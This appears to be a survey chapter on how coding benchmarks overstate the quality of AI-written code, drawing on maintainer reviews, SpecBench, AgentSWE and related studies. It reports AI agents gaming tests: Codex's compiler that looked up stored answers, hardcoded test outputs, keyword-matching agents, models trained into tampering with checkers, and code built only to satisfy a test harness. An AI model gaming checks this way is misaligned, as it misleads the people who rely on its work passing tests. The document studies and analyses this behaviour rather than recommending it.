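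Newly written tasks can still have vague requests. *TestJack* (2026) classified 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks as underspecified, because most models that passed had skipped a possible requirement the request didn't state. These ambiguities don't necessarily cause false rejections. In one task about a scrolling text window, for example, the request can be read two ways, but the official tests check only a setting where both readings give the same result.

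By late 2026, DeepSWE had become one of the benchmarks AI companies quote. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, Vellum lists coding results on DeepSWE, FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents complete tasks on a command line. Meta has also reported DeepSWE scores. Some companies add results from internal benchmarks that outsiders can't inspect, such as OpenAI's "Expert-SWE".

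FrontierCode comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, and a newer version featured in the November launch of GPT-6.2 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It is meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. Maintainers write the grading criteria, which cover design as well as correctness, and a solution that misses an essential criterion gets a zero. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

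## Passing patches reviewed by project maintainers

FrontierCode grades patches against criteria written in advance by maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. A more direct method is to show maintainers a patch and ask whether they would merge it into the project's main codebase. In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, did this with patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have merged only about 40% of them. They rejected some of the others because of bugs and some because of how the code was written. Patches in the second group may still have worked well for users.

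### Blind reviews of 296 patches

METR recruited four maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them all.

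The maintainers reviewed 296 of the models' patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 of the human-written gold patches. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

The researchers made allowances for the models by deleting leftover debugging files and telling maintainers not to mark a patch down for lacking its own tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. They also checked whether maintainers became stricter after seeing several attempts at the same task, and found no sign of it.

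When calculating the scores, the researchers assumed that a maintainer would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. Some good patches fail the tests, but a correction based on a small sample of failed patches gave similar results.

### Human patches as a baseline

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though their projects had merged every one. Perhaps the original reviewers were more lenient, or the projects' standards have risen since. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejected ones were probably close.

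If maintainers reject a third of the patches that their projects once accepted, they are probably rejecting some acceptable AI patches too. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for the human patches. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its corrected rate is 34/68 = 50%, meaning that they accepted its patches half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

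After this correction, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

The corrected gap is less certain than its standard error suggests, because that error doesn't include the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which are part of their own codebases, and accepted them more readily. In that case, the 68% baseline is too high and so the corrected gap is too large.

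Minor remaining fixes don't explain the whole gap. Even when the researchers counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable, test scores were 23.8 points higher. That figure isn't adjusted for the human baseline.

Press coverage often quoted a more dramatic figure from the same data. A model's *time horizon* is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. The difference is large because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate shortens the time horizon a lot. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

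### Bugs, breakages and style

The maintainers could reject a patch for one of three main reasons. *Core functionality* means that the patch doesn't solve the problem or has bugs. *Breaks other code* means that it damages something else in the project. *Code quality* covers verbose code, bad style and disregard for the project's conventions. The first two kinds of problem would hurt users, and they include edge-case failures. A patch with poor code quality may still handle every edge case correctly.

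The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 satisfied the maintainers on barely more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4's only problem was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul points out that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code.

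The maintainers may have missed some bugs because they had to judge the patches without running the projects' tests. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment often missed errors when they only read the code. Maintainers reading a short patch would be especially likely to overlook damage it caused elsewhere in the project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, used larger tasks and had METR's own staff review the patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from the stdlib-js and Hypothesis projects. The staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. Only one of the four passing patches had a functional problem, but none included adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes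 to fix each of the four.

One task shows a functional failure that depends on an edge case. Hypothesis is a Python library that generates example values for testing. A user reported that it couldn't handle a *type alias*, which is a name for another type, such as `Point` for a pair of numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patch looks up the type behind the name and generates values of that type, which works for the user's example.

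But Hypothesis also lets users register their own generator for a type. A user might register one for `Point` that produces only points inside a particular map. The patch ignores that generator and produces points anywhere. The project's tests caught the bug because they covered this case, but a single test based on the user's report would have missed it.

It can be just as hard to tell from the request what other code a change might break. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor wanted to let users leave out certain extra fields when saving data. The first version did this but also changed a public format that other people's programs relied on. A reviewer pointed out that those programs would break and suggested adding an optional parameter instead. Either version would pass a test of the new feature alone.

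*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a code quality problem from a C++ project. The task was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees exactly the same text, but the patch fails the maintainer's criteria. If somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will end up there.

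Sometimes a reviewer can't tell whether a patch handles an edge case correctly. In a stdlib-js task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a function that applies another function to each item in a list. JavaScript lists can have holes, or empty positions. The model's version skips them, as JavaScript's built-in version does, while the human version passes each hole on as an undefined value. No test covered holes, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure which behavior was right.

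### Whether the gap is growing

METR also found that acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, widening the corrected gap by 9.6 points a year. The standard error is 5.5, which gives a 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 20, so the widening could be due to chance. The result also depends on which patches the calculation includes. The table gives standard errors in parentheses, and all rows except the second use the corrected rates.

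| Patches included | Gap (points) | Growth of the gap (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All, uncorrected | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The row for leading models leaves out GPT-5, which didn't have the best benchmark score when it came out. GPT-5 appeared late in the period and did badly on code quality, so it lowers the end of the maintainers' trend line. Without it, the gap might be doing anything from shrinking by 20 points a year to growing by 28. In scikit-learn, the gap seems to have shrunk. The gap appears in every row, though its size varies. It was largest for pytest, but only one maintainer reviewed those patches, so the cause may be a demanding project or a strict reviewer.

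The gap could also widen without passing patches getting worse. If maintainers accepted half of every model's passing patches, the gap would be 15 points for a model that passes the tests on 30% of tasks and 30 points for a later model that passes on 60%.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues from the same data that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. The post fitted several lines to the acceptance rates and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its rate from the others. A flat line had an average squared error of 0.0100 and a steadily rising line had 0.0129, which means they typically missed by about 10 and 11 percentage points. Such a small difference across five models can't show whether there was progress.

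*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) used automatic analysis tools to look for a trend in code quality. It compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than any model whose patches the maintainers reviewed, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2. The newer models solved more tasks on SWE-bench Lite, but on tasks that both models in a pair had solved, the tools found no consistent improvement in quality. However, one of the two tools usually found no difference, and tools like these would probably miss many of the problems maintainers object to, such as code that ignores a project's conventions.

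### One attempt, with no feedback

The models had only one attempt at each task, whereas the human developers could usually revise their patches after reviewers commented. The maintainers' acceptance rates, 40% for the models and 68% for the humans, therefore compare first drafts with finished work. Nobody knows how many human first drafts the same maintainers would have accepted.

METR lists other limits of the study, which covers one benchmark and one agent program. The tasks are old, and the maintainers worked without *continuous integration*, the automatic checks a project normally runs on every proposed change. Maintainers' standards may also change as agents write more of the code.

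Ritter told LeadDev that judgments of code style come down to the maintainer's opinion. The human baseline partly addresses this objection, because the human patches were subject to the same opinions and did much better. But the people who wrote them could learn each project's preferences during the original review.

Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, argued that even a tenfold gap would close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. This would hold only if acceptance by maintainers improves as fast as other AI abilities, and the study's trend data are too noisy to show that it does.

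The researchers also think that better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. Later work suggests that telling a model about a requirement isn't always enough. For their benchmark, He and colleagues took requirements from real code reviews, such as keeping old programs working. For each one, they planted a bug in a different project where the requirement also made sense, then wrote one test for the bug and another for the requirement. Four models produced 644 patches that fixed the planted bugs, but 221 of these (34%) violated the requirement stated in the task.

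That figure doesn't measure how often models break such requirements in ordinary work, because He and colleagues kept a task only if they had a patch that fixed the bug and still broke the requirement. Every task therefore has a known way to fail. The requirements also differ in importance. One task requires an error message to name the data type that the program can't handle, and failing to do that matters less than breaking other people's programs.

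FrontierCode's tasks come with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, but Claude Opus 4.8 still made its `LOG_WARNING()` mistake. In June 2026 the model scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The essential criteria, which Lu and colleagues call *blockers*, cover bad design as well as wrong behavior, so the scores don't show how many rejected patches would have failed users.

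The October version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a programmer should be able to infer from the request and the code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both. Checking for thoroughness is a more direct test of edge cases than an overall verdict on whether to merge, because the agent has to find the second bug itself.

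### Merged code can still be wrong

A maintainer's approval is itself a proxy for good software. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examines 8,106 pull requests containing attempted fixes by five coding agents. Failing tests and incomplete fixes were common reasons for not merging a change, but so were workflow and timing, which have little to do with the code's quality.

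Maintainers also merge changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements of 30 merged patches that coding agents wrote to improve a program's performance. Eighteen improved performance, while nine brought no significant gain or made it worse. Twenty-eight of the patches came with tests, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the patch had improved anything.

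Human-written changes have similar problems. While preparing FrontierCode's October version, Cognition often found subtle edge cases that the projects' merged solutions mishandled. Its reference solutions now differ from the merged ones in 80% of the tasks. Through one of its automated checks, Cognition also found a security vulnerability in a project's own code and reported it to the maintainers.

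## Visible tests and held-out tests: SpecBench and AgentSWE

A maintainer can read a patch of a few dozen lines, but hardly anyone reads every line when a coding agent writes a whole database or compiler. The developer gives the agent a description and some tests, lets it work for hours, and then mostly trusts the tests. Two benchmarks from 2026, SpecBench and AgentSWE, measure how far such visible tests overstate the quality of the result, and both show large gaps. Researchers disagree about whether such a gap means the agent exploited the tests or tried to build a working system and failed.

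### Thirty systems built from scratch

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build 30 systems, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that it can run as often as it likes. Each visible test checks one feature. The held-out tests combine those features, as real use would. A reference program passes both sets, so every task is solvable.

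The researchers define the gap as the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between a program's pass rates on the visible and held-out tests the "reward hacking gap". A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 38 percentage points. They argue that the held-out tests add no requirements, because the specification already describes all the features and includes a warning that people will use them together. A program that follows the specification should therefore pass both sets.

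The researchers did about 2,000 runs using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Newer models have since replaced the OpenAI and Anthropic ones.

### Why JOIN and GROUP BY fail together

One agent built an SQL database that passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. SQL is the standard language for asking questions of a database. To see what went wrong, take two small tables:

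| employees: name | employees: dept_id |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1 |
| Ben | 1 |
| Cara | 2 |

| departments: id | departments: title |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sales |
| 2 | Legal |

A manager wants to know which departments have more than one employee:

```sql
SELECT departments.title, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.title
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
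```

`JOIN` attaches a title to each employee, so Ana and Ben get "Sales" and Cara gets "Legal". `GROUP BY` groups the employees by title, and `HAVING` drops any group with only one person. The answer is Sales, with 2 employees.

The agent had written a separate piece of code, a *handler*, for each of these commands. The `JOIN` handler can pass its tests by matching the rows and printing them, and the `GROUP BY` handler can pass its tests by counting employees per `dept_id`, a column in the employees table. But the manager's query groups by `title`, a column that exists only in the result of the join, and the `JOIN` handler never passed that result on. So the query fails, although every handler works on its own.

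The usual solution is to have each step take a table with named columns and return another. `GROUP BY` then works the same way whether `title` came from a stored table or a join. An agent that fixes one failing test at a time has no reason to build this shared structure if no visible test requires it.

Fifteen features form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, so no test suite can cover every combination. The database task has 15 visible tests and 11 held-out ones. Each held-out test is worth about 9 percentage points, so the 35% amounts to roughly four of the eleven tests.

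### Larger systems, larger gaps

The gap tended to grow with the size of the system. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, or about 8 points for every doubling. The largest gap was 21 points on systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points on systems over 25,000.

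The trend is loose, with size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs had features that were hard to combine, and some long ones split into independent parts.

Size may not be the real cause either, because the number of visible tests hardly changed with it:

| Length of reference program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
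|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The largest systems had about a ninth as many visible tests per line as the smallest. Real projects usually add tests as they grow, so the gap might grow more slowly in them. Most of the short tasks are also in Python, while almost all the long ones are in C, where one memory error can crash the whole program. An experiment that varied the number of tests for the same system could separate these explanations.

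### Stronger models and longer searches

Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, but even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which is a rough guide to programming ability. All the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests and differed only on the held-out tests.

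When visible scores are all near 100%, the gap is roughly the share of held-out tests that a program fails. The finding then means that better models write better programs. That is useful to know because the visible scores didn't reveal it, but it doesn't show that weaker models cheat more.

The researchers also varied how the agents searched for a solution. An outer program repeatedly gives the agent a version of the code, lets it work for up to ten minutes (twenty for compilers), and tests the result. Linear search always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch keeps the best-scoring version so far. AIDE, which some of the same researchers developed, builds a tree of versions and can branch off from the best one. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch and OpenCode with AIDE, so no method reliably produced smaller gaps.

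Longer searches didn't close the gap between visible and held-out test results. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew after the later steps, and in several settings the worst tenth of runs got worse. An agent that keeps adding small fixes to pass visible tests may never restructure the underlying code.

An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, found a steeper rise in a different setting. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up *GPU kernels*, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI training. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible gain was 26 percentage points higher than the share with a real one. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points.

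The study counted every gain on the visible tests without a gain on the hidden tests as reward hacking. That seems too harsh, because an agent could do exactly what the task asked and still be counted as reward hacking. For example, if a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by 1%, which can easily disappear in measurement noise.

The group also tried having the models review their own history for exploits after each improvement. This lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

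### The compiler that stored its answers

One SpecBench run does fit the name "reward hacking". The task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Codex took the visible test programs and ran them through GCC, an existing compiler, to find out what each should print. It then stored the answers in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" works as follows:

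1. It computes a hash of the C program, a short number that serves as a fingerprint of the text.
2. It looks up the fingerprint in the table.
3. It produces a program that prints the stored answer.

This passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. Adding a blank line to one of the visible test programs would probably have broken it, because the fingerprint would no longer have matched.

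Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE kept Codex's lookup table instead because it selected programs by visible score. Goodhart's law would lead us to expect this outcome. A person who looked briefly at the code of both programs would have chosen the compiler.

Such cases were rare. Zhao and colleagues sorted the generated programs by type of failure and found that far more didn't handle edge cases or had features that didn't work together than contained deliberate exploits.

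### Showing the agent the missing tests

If agents build only what the tests check, the obvious remedy is to add visible tests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues first added such tests, then added others about as hard as the held-out tests, which they left unchanged.

On the SQL database, adding combined tests reduced the gap from 35 points to 9. (The run that scored 35% on the held-out tests had a gap of 65 points, which is worse than usual for this task.) The task has 11 held-out tests, so the improvement equals about three tests. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

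The researchers think extra tests help an agent that could build the feature but had no reason to. When the combination is too hard for the agent, more tests only add more conflicting demands. This is plausible, but a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse compiler, because the gap also grows if the agent passes more visible tests while its held-out score stays the same. Some compilers that didn't work at all had a gap of zero because they failed both sets of tests.

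Somebody also has to write the combined tests, and agents aren't yet very good at it. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave newer models detailed specifications of 165 existing programs and had them write each program and its tests as separate tasks. The researchers checked the tests by planting small faults in a correct version of the program and counting how many the tests caught.

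| Model | Reference tests its programs passed | Planted faults its tests caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 50.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 37.7% |

One specification required a command to accept several files. The planted fault made the program ignore every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one file and missed it. The generated tests often lacked such combinations of inputs.

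The pass rates in the middle column are much higher than the held-out scores in SpecBench, and the models reached them without seeing any reference tests. Newer models are probably better at building whole systems. But the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because the *TestSuiteBench* specifications describe every behavior the tests check, and the researchers revised the specifications until few ambiguities remained.

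### What Claude's C compiler accepted

Zhao and colleagues also ran their tests on a C compiler that wasn't built for SpecBench, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in early 2026 in an experiment at Anthropic. It can compile the Linux kernel, and its developers had relied on the GCC torture suite, a large collection of difficult C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. For compilers that agents built within SpecBench using AIDE, the median gap was 55 points.

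Claude's compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, and nearly all its failures were on invalid programs. Of the 299 held-out tests, 61 contain a mistake that a compiler should report. The compiler accepted a program that defined a function to add two numbers and then passed it three. It also accepted one that defined the same variable twice and one that stored text in a variable meant for a number. These are ordinary edge cases for a compiler, because programmers need to know when they make such mistakes. The torture suite includes none of them because it checks only that valid programs run correctly.

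SpecBench's 46 visible compiler tests also mostly cover features of valid programs, such as arithmetic and pointers. A compiler that never reported an error would fail 61 of the 299 held-out tests, or about 20%, even if it combined every feature perfectly. On this task, the gap between visible and held-out scores therefore reflects error reporting as well as how well features work together.

Zhao and colleagues write in the appendix that the compiler passed the whole torture suite and was built under continuous human supervision. But Carlini, who ran the project, gives a pass rate of 99% in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* and says that 16 agents worked in parallel "without active human intervention". He put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or Claude "will solve the wrong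 problem".

### AgentSWE: two examples and six hidden cases

SpecBench agents had dozens of visible tests for most tasks, but customers often provide only a description and an example or two. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests that situation by asking coding agents to build other AI agents. In ten *Creation* tasks, the coding agent starts from an empty folder and builds an agent that, for example, translates scientific papers or fixes bugs. In ten *Editing* tasks, it adds features to an existing agent, and in five *Optimization* tasks, it tries to raise an agent's score on a public benchmark.

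For each Creation and Editing task, the coding agent sees written requirements and two example cases. It can submit its work several times and gets a score and comments based on the examples. The researchers then freeze the program and run it on six hidden cases. In the translation task, one example is a short English note with a scanned page, to be translated into Chinese. One hidden case is a two-column paper in which a paragraph continues on the next page, to be translated into Japanese. The written requirements cover both cases.

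Five models took part, all running in Codex. The table gives their average scores on the hidden cases, out of 100.

| Model | Creation | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Eleven of the 50 Creation runs finished development with a score of at least 90 on the examples. Those eleven averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50 runs, so an excellent score on the examples did not indicate a better agent.

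Qwen3.6 produced the clearest case of tailoring. Its database agent looked for phrases from the two examples, such as "recognized net sales", and ran prewritten queries for each. It never called the language model that was supposed to analyze the request. It scored 96 on the examples. On five of the six hidden cases, it stopped after a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognize the request, and on the sixth it looked for a table that didn't exist.

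But many agents didn't work. Of the 270 hidden Creation runs that the researchers could trace, 58% failed a basic check, nearly always because the program exited with an error or ran out of time. Some crashed while reading the input. An agent that crashes on an unfamiliar file has missed an edge case, but the crash isn't evidence that its builder was exploiting the score.

The Optimization tasks allow a fairer comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool, and the hidden ones weren't meant to test anything extra. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Part of this gap comes from selection, since the version that scores best on a few dozen cases is often also the luckiest. Another part comes from tailoring to the visible cases. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote instructions for the kinds of office task it had seen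 and used keywords to choose among them. Its score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell 15.1 on the hidden ones.

More examples helped only up to a point. On two Creation tasks, going from no examples to two raised the average hidden score by about 30 points. Going from two to four left the score unchanged on one task and lowered it from 33.5 to 15.2 on the other. Each average comes from three attempts, so the drop may be due to chance. The first increase shows that agents need visible examples to check whether their programs run at all, even though they may also tailor their programs to those examples.

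### How much the judge and the sample limit

A model judge graded the Creation and Editing results against a list of criteria. For Creation, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also drafted the task materials, was one of the coding agents being tested, and ran inside the finished agents. It may have favored work by its own model family, though it gave both DeepSeek models higher average scores than itself. The judge's errors can't explain the zeros for runs that crashed, because automatic checks had already assigned those scores. Its errors matter more for middling scores, where it decides how much credit a translation or analysis deserves.

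Six hidden cases are also very few. In a repeat of the Creation tasks with more time per case, a theorem-proving agent scored 100 on its examples and 16.7 on the hidden cases, or one of six. One more success would have doubled its hidden score. The main comparison has only one attempt per model and task, and repeated attempts can vary widely, as when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on the same Editing task. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is better. The gap between example and hidden scores is more secure, because in the repeat of the Creation tasks the example score was higher on all ten tasks, with an average of 70.3 against 31.5 on the hidden cases.

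### Does a gap show reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking and a gap of zero as its absence. Yet they write of the SQL database that "this is not the agent deliberately reward hacking". Neither their definition nor the ordinary one requires intent. Reward hacking ordinarily means raising a score by means that don't serve the score's purpose. But a `JOIN` handler does serve that purpose, because it is part of a real, unfinished database.

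In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view of held-out failures. They write that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking", because ordinary mistakes produce the same result. Two of their examples, both from small Qwen models, show the difference between reward hacking and an ordinary mistake. In the first, the model had to write a function that adds up squares under certain rules. The visible tests used the lists [1, 2, 3] and [1, 4, 9], with the answers 6 and 14. The model's program only checks whether the input is one of those two lists, then returns the matching answer if it is and 0 if it isn't.

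The other task concerns a video game in which each attack poisons a character for a fixed time, and the program must calculate the total time the character is poisoned. If attacks at seconds 1 and 2 each poison the character for two seconds, the effects overlap and the total is three seconds, but the model's program returns two. The program uses a general method that handles overlaps incorrectly, and none of the visible tests had an overlap. Both programs pass every visible test and fail hidden ones, but only the first contains the tests' answers.

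Khalifa and colleagues use a formula like SpecBench's in their main experiment. A model has to combine some numbers to reach a target and can edit both the solution and the file that checks it. The formula makes more sense here because a wrong answer can pass only if the model has tampered with the checker or the problem.

That experiment also shows how easily some models can learn to cheat. The researchers trained small open models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which involved cheating. After further training with a reward for passing the check, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its answers, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing programs that exploited the visible tests rose from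 3% to 38%.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) examined how often a failed held-out test reveals a hack, using 145 difficult contest problems. The researchers gave Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro most of the tests for each problem and held back the rest. Across the three agents, only nine programs passed all the visible tests and failed a held-out one. The researchers classified four as honest attempts, two as having answers written into the code, and three as using shortcuts that don't solve the general problem, such as always returning 0 for large inputs. Three other programs used shortcuts but passed every test, including the held-out ones.

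Nine programs are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and contest problems are much smaller than compilers. Still, held-out tests flagged some legitimate programs and missed some dubious ones. Model judges that read the code did better, and two of them made no mistakes on these problems. However, there were only 12 true cases to find, and people mainly reviewed programs that some method had already flagged.

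Gabor and colleagues also found that bad tests encourage cheating. On nine further problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex wrote test answers into its code on four of those nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. An honest solution often couldn't pass, so the only way to get a full score was to copy the expected output. An agent may hack a test because the test is unfair, even if it would have solved the problem under a fair test.

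### A perfect score with the product missing

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz describe a failure that held-out tests of the same kind would miss in *Building to the Test* (2026). They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, using Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive table for web pages as a *library*, a package of code that other programs can use. Tests can check such a library only through a web page that uses it, so 222 tests ran on a demonstration page.

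In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests and built real libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve, it could run the tests but not read them, and eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222. In seven of those eleven, however, the agent had put at least some of the table's working code in the demonstration page, and the library had either unused code or no code for those features. When the researchers disabled one library's code for resizing columns, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The tests had never run that code, so the perfect score didn't show whether it worked.

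Both models built a real library when they had no tests to run, so inability doesn't explain this. Ma and colleagues call it "building to the test" rather than reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and every behavior they reported really worked. By the broader definition, though, it looks like reward hacking. The instructions asked for reusable parts and ruled out a demonstration page that did everything itself, and in one run GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Extra tests on the same page would have passed too, so SpecBench's formula would have given a gap of about zero.

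The gap is therefore a good measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality on the held-out tests, but a poor measure of reward hacking. A gap of the same size can come from stored answers, from a missing structure that no visible test required, or from a problem that was too hard. SpecBench has a likely example of each. Codex's lookup table of stored answers is a hack. The typical SQL database was probably within the agents' ability, since most of its gap disappeared once they saw combined tests. The compiler's gap did not shrink with more tests, which fits a problem that was too hard but doesn't rule out tailoring to the visible tests.

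The cause of a failure matters mainly to whoever has to fix the program. A reviewer would find the lookup table by reading the code, and a few more tests would be enough to get most of the database fixed, but an agent that can't yet write a sound compiler needs a better model or human help.

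## Code that works and can be attacked

The hidden tests in SpecBench and AgentSWE imitate ordinary users, who run into bugs by chance. If only one request in a million triggers a bug, few users will notice it. But an attacker looks for that request and sends it on purpose, so its rarity in ordinary use no longer matters. Security flaws are therefore the clearest example of edge cases that normal tests miss.

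Since 2025, several benchmarks have tested both whether each program works and whether it resists attack. In the largest recent one, from October 2026, the best agent wrote working code for 91% of the tasks, but wrote code that both worked and resisted attack for only 25% of them.

### A download page that gives away passwords

Suppose the request is: "Let visitors download a report by name." The server keeps the reports in the folder `/srv/app/reports`, and a model writes this:

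```python
from pathlib import Path

REPORTS = Path("/srv/app/reports")

def download(name):
    return (REPORTS / name).read_bytes()
```

The `/` joins the folder and the name. The functional tests cover `march.pdf`, `2026/march.pdf` in a subfolder, and a report that doesn't exist, which should cause an error. The program passes all three.

In a file path, `..` means "go up one folder". If an attacker asks for `../settings.env`, the program opens `/srv/app/settings.env`, where many applications keep their database password. Asking for `/etc/passwd` also works, because Python drops the folder when joining it to a name that starts with a slash. This flaw is called *path traversal*.

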